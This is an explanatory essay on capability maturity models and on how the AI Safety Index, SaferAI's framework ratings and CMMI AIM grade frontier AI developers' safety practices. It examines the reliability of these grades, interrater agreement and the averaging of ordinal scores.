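# Rating AI developers' safety practices with capability maturity models, and how reliable such ratings are likely to be

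## What a capability maturity model is and whom it was built to grade

A capability maturity model is a scale for grading how well an organisation works. Its makers list the practices they expect of a well-run organisation, sort them into levels, usually five, and train assessors to check which ones an organisation actually follows. The organisation gets the highest level whose practices it has in place. The design comes from the US Department of Defense, which in the 1980s wanted a way to judge the companies that wrote its software.

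Regulators, buyers and investors now have a similar problem with the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each company runs a safety programme and describes it in its own terms, so anyone deciding which to inspect first or buy from would like a grade that means the same thing for all of them. Several groups already publish grades of AI developers. A maturity model is an obvious candidate for grading them more carefully, because assessors have used such models for nearly forty years and researchers have studied how well the grades hold up. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) put the number of appraisals up to then in the thousands. The *CMMI Technical Report* (2026), from CMMI Institute, which runs the best-known model today, lists 24,246 for 2020 to 2025 alone.

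### Practices, processes and levels

*Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) defines a process, roughly, as a sequence of tasks that produces a desired result when people perform it properly. A practice is one particular thing an organisation does in carrying out a process. Watts Humphrey, who devised the five-level ladder, had come from IBM to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

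In *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987) turned the maturity levels into yes-or-no questions, several of which concern how an organisation deals with errors in code. At Level 2, the questions include whether it gathers statistics on the errors it finds in code and tests. At Level 3, they include whether it holds code reviews and follows up every problem a review raises until it is closed. At Level 4, the question is whether it forecasts how many errors it will find and compares the forecast with the actual count. By Level 5, the organisation studies why errors happen and changes its way of working to prevent them. A contractor that keeps statistics and reviews its code, but has never forecast an error count, looks like a Level 3 on this process.

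An appraisal is the procedure for grading an organisation or one of its processes. In the 1987 version, a trained team visits the contractor, goes through the questions with people from several projects, and asks for documents or demonstrations to support the most important answers. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a number, called a maturity level when it describes the whole organisation and a capability level when it describes a single process. Many later models replace yes-or-no answers with a rating of each practice as not, partially, largely or fully achieved.

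For an AI developer, the process might be testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release. At the lowest level, staff run whatever tests occur to them in the time left. At a higher level, they follow a written procedure for every model, and at a still higher level they keep records that show how often the tests miss something.

Humphrey and Sweet's group stated the two premises behind this approach. The first is that a product's quality comes in large part from the quality of the process used to make it. The second is that past experience predicts future performance. They allowed exceptions to the second premise, so they thought a buyer should look at a contractor's plans for improvement as well as its present state. They also conceded that good software practice was "only now developing" and that no well-accepted measures of it existed yet. They meant to use the questionnaire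 at first to find out what normal practice was. AI safety is in much the same condition today, which makes the early history of these models more relevant to it than their polished later versions.

### What changes at each of the five levels

Humphrey's levels are initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. The names don't explain much, so the levels are easier to understand from what an organisation has to add at each step.

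An organisation at the initial level, Level 1, works without formal procedures, estimates or plans, or has them but doesn't enforce them. Humphrey's test is how the organisation behaves in a crisis. If it drops its procedures when a deadline is near and goes back to just coding and testing, it is probably at Level 1, whatever its manuals contain.

An organisation needs four controls to reach the repeatable level, Level 2. Project managers plan the work before they make commitments. Senior managers review the plans, and check progress each quarter. An assurance group that reports separately to senior management checks that people do the work in the agreed way; Humphrey thought this group should be 5 to 10 per cent of the size of the development staff. Someone also controls changes to the requirements and the code. The organisation can then repeat what it has done before, but it tends to believe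 that it has mastered the problem, which Humphrey thought dangerous. Its ability comes from experience with similar work, so it can lose that ability when it adopts a new tool, takes on a new kind of product or reorganises. A team that has written compilers may well fail at a control program. If he was right, Level 2 is risky for an AI developer, because each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked.

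To reach the defined level, the organisation writes down a standard way of working and uses it on every project. It appoints a group that works only on improving the process (1 to 2 per cent of the development staff, rarely fewer than four people), and it introduces methods such as design and code inspections. New staff no longer have to learn everything by word of mouth. But the organisation still has little data on how well its process works.

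At the managed level, staff measure the cost and quality of each step, keep the results in a shared database and analyse them. This is expensive and easy to do badly. Humphrey pointed out that lines of code per month of work can vary more than a hundredfold depending on how people count. At the optimizing level, managers use the figures to change the process itself. In Humphrey's example, finding and fixing a bug took about one to four hours by inspection and 15 to 20 hours in testing, so an organisation that knows its own figures will shift some of its effort from testing to inspection.

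Humphrey said that the levels matched the historical phases through which software organisations actually improve. He had tried the method on some 35 projects in ten organisations, which is a modest basis for a claim about how organisations in general develop. El Emam and Goldenson describe an earlier stage model, Richard Nolan's hypothesis of 1973, which derived four stages of growth for corporate computing departments from the budgets of three firms. It went into the textbooks, and other researchers then tested it. A later review of their work found that most of the hypothesis's testable claims had failed, and that the various signs of maturity did not reliably rise together. Humphrey worked independently of Nolan, and the failure of Nolan's model does not show that Humphrey's is wrong. But a single grade for a whole organisation makes most sense if its practices tend to improve together,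 and whether they do has to be tested.

### From defence contracts to CMMI and SPICE

The Department of Defense set up the Software Engineering Institute in December 1984, when software costs were growing at about 12 per cent a year by Humphrey's figure. The Air Force then asked for a way to tell which contractors could do the work. Humphrey published the scale of maturity levels in June 1987, and the questionnaire followed in September, with help from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the government. El Emam and Goldenson note that the British Ministry of Defence and large commercial buyers of critical systems had difficulties similar to the American military's.

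The institute replaced the questionnaire with the Capability Maturity Model for software, or CMM, which fully described the practices at each level. The first version appeared in 1991, and *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) revised it two years later. Imitations followed for testing, requirements, maintenance, systems engineering and the management of staff. By the end of the 1990s, industry, government and the institute were jointly merging the main ones into Capability Maturity Model Integration, or CMMI.

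The sponsors of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard developed alongside the CMM, wanted a common framework for the many public and private models then in use. People often call the standard SPICE, for Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination, which is also the name of the trials in which its developers tested it. El Emam and Jung (2000) explain in *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* that, unlike with the CMM, assessors using the standard give each process its own capability level, from 0 to 5. An organisation can choose to have them assess only the processes that matter to its business. The ISO/IEC 33000 series has since replaced the standard, but much of the research on how far assessors agree used 15504.

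The same level name can refer to different levels in different models, which can confuse readers who compare sources. "Managed" was Level 4 in 1987 and is Level 2 in CMMI.

| Level | Humphrey's framework, 1987 | CMMI | ISO/IEC 15504 (one process) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Incomplete |
| 1 | Initial | Initial | Performed |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managed | Managed |
| 3 | Defined | Defined | Established |
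| 4 | Managed | Quantitatively managed | Predictable |
| 5 | Optimizing | Optimizing | Optimizing |

Carnegie Mellon no longer owns CMMI. CMMI Institute runs it, and the institute's *Acknowledgements* page lists the owner as ISACA, a professional association best known for certifying information systems auditors. The institute's *CMMI Model & Viewer Release Notes* date version 2.0 to March 2018 and version 3.0 to April 2023. The current version, 4.0, dates from mid-2026, and the institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) has reflected it since July.

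Version 4.0, called CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM), is mainly concerned with whether a business gets value from AI without taking on too much risk. It could easily be mistaken for a tool designed to rate AI developers, because it adds material on AI to all 31 of the model's practice areas, one of its eight domains is safety, and according to CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM Executive Summary* (2026) it applies to organisations that build AI as well as to those that buy or use it. ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model* lists IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation as the organisations that went through the pilot appraisals. These are service firms and contractors, and none is known for training frontier models.

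### Who was doing the grading, and of whom

In the original arrangement, the buyer was a public body and the organisations being appraised were mostly private contractors. The buyer had power over them because it could refuse the contract. It also wanted something fairly definite, which was working software at the agreed time and price. The arrangement survives in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the US Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) uses to check how its contractors protect information. CMMI Institute announced that ISACA now certifies the assessors for this programme.

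Later models were built to grade governments themselves. The US Government Accountability Office wrote one for grading how federal agencies manage their information technology investments, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre wrote one for grading countries on cybersecurity.

According to CMMI Institute's technical report, 79 per cent of the units that CMMI assessors have graded since 2020 are in China, and nearly 90 per cent of the appraisals covered units with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Most of these units write software. CMMI's long record is therefore mainly a record of small software teams with customers to satisfy, and applying its lessons to a handful of very large AI companies is a considerable leap.

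### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable available. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, points at which a model could do enough harm that the company must add protections. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could use to run the model. All twelve companies promise safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, but only eight name conditions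 under which they would halt development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

In a maturity model, "capability" means how well an organisation carries out a process, and more of it is good. The word has a different meaning in safety frameworks, where it refers to what an AI model can do, and more of it means more danger.

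An appraisal would also look beyond the framework. Humphrey allowed that a Level 1 organisation may have formal procedures, but said it lacks a way to make sure people use them. By that reasoning, a developer could publish an excellent framework and still be at Level 1. To rate it higher, an assessor would need to see what its staff did with the last few models, especially when a release date was close.

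### Appraisal for improvement and appraisal for selection

An organisation can appraise itself to learn what to fix, or a buyer can appraise it to decide whether to hire it. Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues offered their questionnaire for both purposes, and ISO/IEC 15504 has a separate guide for each. Some writers call the first an "assessment" and the second an "evaluation", as El Emam and Goldenson observe, but many others use "assessment" for both.

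The purpose of an appraisal matters because people answer the same question differently depending on how their answers will be used. An engineer who admits that nobody follows the change-control procedure helps the firm find a problem if the appraisal is for improvement, but may lose the firm a contract if it is for selection.

Humphrey warned from the start that process data "must not be used to compare projects or individuals", because the data will get worse once managers judge people by it. He added that few people give reliable information on their own performance. He was referring to measurements such as productivity, and his warning was a judgement not based on a study. But his reasoning applies at least as well to maturity levels. Three months after his warning, he and his colleagues issued a questionnaire for comparing rival bidders.

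They did include some safeguards. A single team was to visit all the bidders, so that the questions would be interpreted the same way for each, and it was to ask for evidence from particular projects. Managers could dispute the findings before the team left. Bidders also deliberately received the questions in advance, in the hope that they would prepare by improving their practices, though they could also prepare by rehearsing their answers.

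One appraisal often serves both improvement and selection. CMMI Institute recommends its levels as a guide to improvement and, in the same technical report, as a way to gain credibility with customers and stand out from competitors. An organisation may therefore commission an appraisal to learn from it and then quote the level in its next bid, and its staff will know this when assessors interview them. A grade that a regulator, buyer or investor will use to compare AI developers is a selection appraisal from the outset, however willingly the developers cooperate, and assessors should expect answers meant to earn a good grade.

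## How AI developers' safety practices are rated now

The groups that rate AI developers today grade them from outside, using what the companies publish and sometimes their answers to a questionnaire, without the visits and interviews of a traditional appraisal. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, do this in the most detail. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, a panel of experts gives nine developers letter grades. SaferAI scores developers' safety frameworks against a long checklist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method and reports its scores for twelve companies.

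Zach Stein-Perlman ran a smaller effort, a website called AI Lab Watch, which was last updated in September 2025. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions another, an assessment of developers' risk management from UC Berkeley in April 2026. Neither the AI Safety Index nor SaferAI's checklist is a maturity model. CMMI AIM is one, but CMMI Institute designed it for businesses in general.

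### What the raters look at

The Future of Life Institute's staff collect facts on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests for dangerous abilities that a company ran on its flagship model, and whether outsiders took part. Current Harms (nine) covers scores on safety benchmarks, known incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (four) covers published policies, and Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human ability. Governance and Accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. Information Sharing (ten) covers disclosures, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

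Only some of what the index grades would count as practice in a maturity model. Benchmark scores are results, and endorsing the October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence is taking a political position. That endorsement counts under Information Sharing, as does answering the institute's own survey. A company could therefore raise its grade without changing how it tests its models. This is defensible in an index of responsible conduct, but the Risk Assessment grade is a better guide than the total to how well a safety programme works.

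For each indicator, the staff fill in a grading sheet with one column per company. They draw on research papers, policies, interviews, press reports and system cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model. In the row on biological and chemical risk, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gives the company's conclusion, its reasons and five kinds of test, including attempts by nine biologists and two chemists to get dangerous help from the model. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned".

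That phrase could mean that a company ran no tests or that it ran some and didn't report them. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies report, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

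The 35-question survey, sent in April 2026, was meant to fill some of these gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and took the top five places in the ranking. Companies with more to show may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself improve the grade, because responding is one of the indicators and the answers provide evidence that would otherwise be missing. The index can't separate the two explanations. xAI, which had answered the previous surveys, didn't answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh.

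Companies are also hard to compare across countries, because American developers tend to publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers work under binding rules, official standards and drafts of both, which they may follow before they have to. The institute says it isn't obvious whether a company's own promise or a draft standard is more likely to affect what the company does. It gives the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain and leaves the judgement to them.

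SaferAI avoids many of these problems by rating only companies' safety frameworks. It covers the twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework and did so, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA as well as the better-known frontier developers. Its first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Large companies publish more, which could bias the scores in their favour, and system cards vary in detail even within one company. A system card also reports what a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to doing something every time.

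The 65 criteria adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers finding out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is near the limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. One criterion, for example, is whether the framework states the most harm the company would accept from each type of risk, perhaps as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons.

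Because of this narrower scope, SaferAI rates what companies promise rather than what they do. A company can score well for having danger thresholds even if it sets them far too high, and a company with careful practices will score badly if its framework is thin. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

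For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and refers to evidence SaferAI collected, though its own reviewers assign the grades. Agreement between the two ratings about a company's framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two teams that each chose their own questions and found their own evidence.

### How the raters turn evidence into grades

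The index's seven reviewers include computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, governance researchers, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. All seven receive the full set of grading sheets, but the institute assigns each of them the domains closest to their field, so not every reviewer grades every domain. Reviewers give each company a letter grade from A+ to F in each domain they grade, and may add a justification.

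The institute gives reviewers a grading scale that describes absolute standards, so that a company isn't simply marked against its rivals. It also lists relevant legal requirements, such as those of California's Senate Bill 53, but only as background. The reviewers don't grade the indicators one by one, and the institute sets no weights for combining them. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about a company's testing and still give it different letter grades, because one cares most about outside testers and the other about how hard the company tried to draw out its model's dangerous abilities.

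There is a good argument for letting reviewers choose their own weights, because nobody knows which safety practices matter most and fixed weights would falsely imply that somebody does. An expert can also notice that a company has both an impressive whistleblowing policy and a record of suppressing dissent, which is roughly what reviewers said about Meta. But the grade then depends on the reviewer's priorities as well as on the company. Reviewers also treated missing evidence differently. On the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

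SaferAI leaves its raters less room. They give each company one of seven scores on each criterion:

| Score | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | It addresses it in part, with few details |
| 50% | It addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | It addresses it well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It addresses it comprehensively |
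| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the two ends because the raters thought that distinguishing a bare mention from no mention needed more precision than judgements in the middle. Vague wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" a pause scores lower than "we will" pause. Each criterion has a checklist, but Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could sometimes disagree about whether a passage scores 25 or 50 per cent.

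One researcher first scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. This probably catches misreadings and should make the scores more consistent across companies. But the reviewers saw a score before forming their own view, so their eventual agreement is weak evidence of what scores they would have given independently.

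The division of labour also makes it harder to compare one dimension with another. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues plausibly suggest that this gap exists because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI needs methods that are still being developed. But a more generous first scorer for governance would produce the same pattern, and the later review wouldn't necessarily correct it because it looked for consistency between companies.

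Anyone can check SaferAI's ratings, which is a major advantage. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, SaferAI publishes the score, the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A reader could rate fifty of these pairs again without seeing the original scores, then compare the results. Readers can't properly do this with the index because the institute publishes the grading sheets but keeps the individual grades confidential.

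### What the totals are

To calculate an overall score, the institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. The next section discusses whether averaging such grades is legitimate. The table shows the results for summer 2026 next to the letter grades from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

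| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Letter | Letter, winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated | No |

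The companies' letter grades depend partly on how the institute rounds their scores. In the institute's table, a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value, so Anthropic's 2.66 falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise the grades of six of the nine companies: Anthropic to a B-, OpenAI to a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D, and xAI and DeepSeek to a D-, leaving only Mistral with a failing grade. The institute's report is inconsistent about OpenAI's 2.28, which is a C in the tables and a C+ in the text.

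Each domain has equal weight, but Information Sharing has ten indicators and Safety Frameworks has four. An indicator about frameworks therefore counts on average two and a half times as much as one about disclosure. The total also hides large differences between a company's domain grades. Anthropic has a B+ for Information Sharing but a D+ for Existential Safety, the highest grade any company received in that domain. A buyer worried about leaks of customer data and a regulator worried about loss of control would need to look at the grades for different domains.

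The institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can follow companies over time, but the summer edition had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer. A small change in a company's score since the winter may come from the new indicators or the new reviewer.

SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are, takes the weighted average within each dimension, and counts the four dimensions equally. A company can earn the points for some criteria in more than one way, for instance by commissioning thorough outside evaluations instead of running its own. The scores are percentages of full marks.

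| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
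| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The median score is 18 per cent, and a framework that combined the best provision from each company would reach 54 per cent. Companies score lowest on quite basic points. All of them score below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and none scores above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it needn't mean that they favoured G42, but a company advised by its rater is likely to know what the rater is looking for.

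These scores are out of date because they rate Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The criteria are older, since Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes an earlier release that also used 65 criteria.

How bad a score of 34 per cent is depends on the checklist. Before the first AI safety summit in 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence worked with 15 researchers to score companies on 42 practices that the British government had recommended. The best company met 82 per cent of them. SaferAI's much lower score two years later mostly reflects a stricter standard, which it deliberately took from industries with decades of experience. SaferAI says that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Its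 percentages are useful for comparing frameworks and seeing what each one lacks, but they don't estimate how much of the risk a company has under control.

### Whether the raters agree with one another

None of these raters has published a figure for interrater agreement, which is how far independent raters give the same ratings when shown the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute could calculate one because it already has several experts' separate grades for each domain, but it publishes only the averages. Readers can't tell whether an average of 2.0 comes from reviewers who all gave a C or from some who gave an A and others who gave an F. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent.

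SaferAI has less to publish on agreement between raters, because its raters worked by review and revision and may never have produced two independent sets of scores to compare. Stelling and colleagues offer their published reasoning as the main safeguard against subjective judgement. This does help, but it shows only why a rater gave a score, not how often a second rater would have given the same one.

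An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), would have made disagreement visible by having outsiders grade frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Three concern whether the company will follow it, including whether the people responsible have the resources and independence they need. The last two concern whether outsiders can understand and check the framework. The rubric has 21 indicators to help graders, such as whether the company monitors compliance and whether the framework includes safety margins.

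The letter grades have general definitions that leave a lot to the grader's judgment. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and a C means that the framework meets the core of the criterion but shows slightly less effort than the stakes require. Alaga and colleagues admit that scores might be inconsistent and that people might struggle to distinguish between six grades.

They suggested three ways of using the rubric. In a survey, independent experts (ideally more than 20) would grade each framework separately, and the organisers could report how far the grades varied as well as the average. In a Delphi study, experts would grade, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades. This may improve the grades, though experts may also shift theirs towards those of the most prominent participant. In an audit, the graders would have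 access to staff and confidential documents, which would make the process much more like an appraisal.

The rubric seems to have remained a proposal. The paper's only grades are invented ones for five imaginary frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues list the rubric among criteria that were proposed but not applied. Even one survey of 20 experts would have shown which of the seven criteria people can grade consistently. The best available evidence on how closely such ratings agree comes from older research on software appraisals.

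### CMMI AIM and the difference between a score and a level

CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM*, the product page for the model, advertises defined capability levels, progressive maturity levels and independent appraisal, which the index and SaferAI's checklist lack. The model's eight domains are safety, data, development, people, security, services, suppliers and virtual work. According to CMMI Institute, nearly half of the practices in the model's 31 practice areas now have additions about AI. An organisation can have assessors grade it on this material through a new "AIM view", which leaves its ordinary CMMI appraisal unchanged.

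As described in the CMMI Institute's summary, the maturity model barely covers the risks for which frontier developers write safety frameworks. The risks the summary raises for company boards are security, data protection, ethics and regulatory exposure. It describes the safety domain as ensuring "solution-level and societal safety", and so reducing the likelihood and severity of harm from AI. A broad reading could include an AI model that helps with biological weapons, but the summary mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. A developer might reach a high level by managing data, staff and suppliers well while having no convincing way to test for dangerous abilities.

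The launch material also doesn't name any frontier developer that has been appraised. CMMI Institute lists one pilot participant, from KPMG, as a member of the working group that wrote the content, so the pilots weren't an entirely independent test. The institute says its appraisal method helps increase reliability and cut costs, and it quotes an unnamed pilot representative who said participants expected the model to improve profits. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the institute gives no figures on agreement between appraisals to support the reliability claim.

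Of the four schemes, only CMMI AIM is a true maturity model. The index consists of expert grades. Its letters have an order, but a B doesn't require any particular practice that a C lacks, and two companies can earn the same letter for different reasons. The A to F rubric would also produce expert grades, but on narrower questions. Alaga and colleagues preferred to keep the seven grades separate because a single overall score would lose too much information.

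SaferAI rates companies with a weighted checklist. Its criteria resemble the practices in a maturity model, and its seven possible scores are a finer version of the usual four (not, partially, largely or fully achieved). But a company can make up for a low score on one part of the checklist with a high score on another, as Anthropic's 49 per cent for governance makes up for its 21 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation. In Humphrey's maturity model, an organisation that lacks a basic practice stays at the lowest level however good the rest of its work is.

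The choice between the two would make a large difference to AI developers. For example, Humphrey required a separate assurance group at Level 2. SaferAI's closest criterion is probably the one on internal audit, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on it. If an assessor applied Humphrey's rule strictly and relied only on the companies' frameworks, those seven would all be at Level 1, whatever their overall percentages. Some of them may well have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, so an assessor would have to ask. Someone would also have to decide which practices belong at which level, because SaferAI weights its criteria but doesn't put them in order.

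## Turning practice ratings into a level

Designing a maturity model involves deciding which practices belong at which level and choosing a rule for combining many practice ratings into one level. A sound rule uses only information that the ratings contain. An organisation at Level 4 ranks above one at Level 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as mature, or that the step from Level 1 to Level 2 is as big as the step from Level 3 to Level 4.

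An ordinal scale gives the order of its levels but not the distances between them. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much people can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, they can replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order. Levels 1 to 4 could become 10, 20, 21 and 500 and still rank organisations the same way. A claim about the levels is safe only if it stays true under every such relabelling.

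Claims about order, such as that developer A is at a higher level than developer B or that no developer has passed Level 3, stay true if the levels are renumbered in the same order. Claims about the median do too, because the same organisation stays in the middle of the ranking. Claims about averages often depend on the numbering, because renumbering can change which of two groups has the higher mean. This can't happen on a scale with equal steps, such as temperature. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two cities was warmer on average.

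### When averages do no harm

Researchers often average ordinal scores. Stevens allowed the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often gives useful results, but he said that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. He was firmer in a later passage, quoted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, where he said that anyone who wants to interpret an average in the usual sense needs "more than an ordinal assignment of numerals". Researchers still disagree over whether they can ignore the limits of ordinal scales, in a debate that Rutkowski (2025) describes as more than 70 years long.

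An average is safe for comparing two developers when their ranking doesn't depend on the distances between levels. This can be checked by sorting each developer's scores from lowest to highest and comparing the lists position by position. If one developer is at least as high in every position, and higher in at least one, it has the higher mean whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, provided they keep the levels in order. (This assumes that all areas have equal weight and use the same numbers.) For example, a developer with scores of 2, 3 and 4 ranks above one with 1, 3 and 3 whatever the distances between levels. If each developer is higher in at least one position, the ranking depends on those distances, which nobody knows.

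Averages are fairly reliable for comparing developers when one scores much higher than the other in every area, but unreliable when the developers are close overall and have different strengths. The Future of Life Institute averages letter grades in its AI Safety Index, so the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) could easily depend on the numerical value it gives each letter, while Anthropic's lead over Mistral probably doesn't.

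### Staged and continuous models

The CMM is a staged model, which means its makers assigned each practice area to a level. Level 2 has six areas, including project planning and quality assurance. Level 3 has seven, including training and peer review. Level 4 has two, and Level 5 has three. Each area has a few goals, and *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) counts 52 in all.

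Assessors first decide whether the organisation meets each goal. They count an area as satisfied if the organisation meets every goal in that area. The organisation reaches Level 2 if it satisfies every Level 2 area, Level 3 if it also satisfies every Level 3 area, and so on. An organisation that meets 51 goals but misses one at Level 2 is at Level 1. Assessors can leave out an area that doesn't apply, and they didn't rate the management of subcontractors in 504 of the 676 appraisals that Jung and Goldenson studied.

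In a continuous model, such as ISO/IEC 15504, each area gets its own capability level, and the result is a profile of levels. El Emam and Goldenson describe staged models as ordering processes and continuous models as ordering capabilities. In the CMM, a staged model, peer review is a Level 3 area, so an organisation can neglect it and still reach Level 2. In a continuous model, assessors could rate peer review separately, from 0 to 5.

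The difference would matter a great deal for AI developers. If the designer of a staged model put the security of model weights at Level 4, a developer could reach Level 3 with hardly any weight security. The designer of a continuous model doesn't have to decide which areas come first, but anyone who later wants a single grade will face that decision when combining the ratings in the profile.

### From four ratings to a capability level

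ISO/IEC 15504 breaks its capability levels into nine attributes, one for Level 1 and two for each level above it. Carmakers and their suppliers still use a close descendant of this scheme, which VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026) sets out in full. (VDA QMC is the quality management centre of the German car industry's association.) Assessors judge how far a process achieves each attribute and choose one of four ratings:

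| Rating | Achievement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0–15% | Little or none |
| Partially achieved | Over 15%, up to 50% | Some achievement, parts of it unpredictable |
| Largely achieved | Over 50%, up to 85% | A systematic approach with some weaknesses |
| Fully achieved | Over 85% | A complete approach with no significant weaknesses |

A process reaches a level if assessors rate the attributes of that level as at least largely achieved and all the attributes below it as fully achieved. Suppose that they use this rule on a developer's process for testing new models for dangerous abilities:

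| Level | Attribute | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process achieves its purpose | Fully |
| 2 | Staff plan and monitor the work | Fully |
| 2 | Staff control the documents and other outputs | Largely |
| 3 | The organisation has a standard process | Fully |
| 3 | Projects use the standard process | Fully |
| 4 | Staff analyse measurements of the process | Largely |
| 4 | Staff use the measurements to control it | Largely |
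| 5 | The organisation looks for innovations | Not |
| 5 | It puts the innovations into practice | Not |

The process is at Level 2 because document control is only largely achieved, and Level 3 requires it to be fully achieved. If the assessors had scored document control at 86 per cent instead of 85, they would have rated it fully achieved, and the process would have reached Level 4. A reader who sees only the final level can't tell how close the process came to Level 4.

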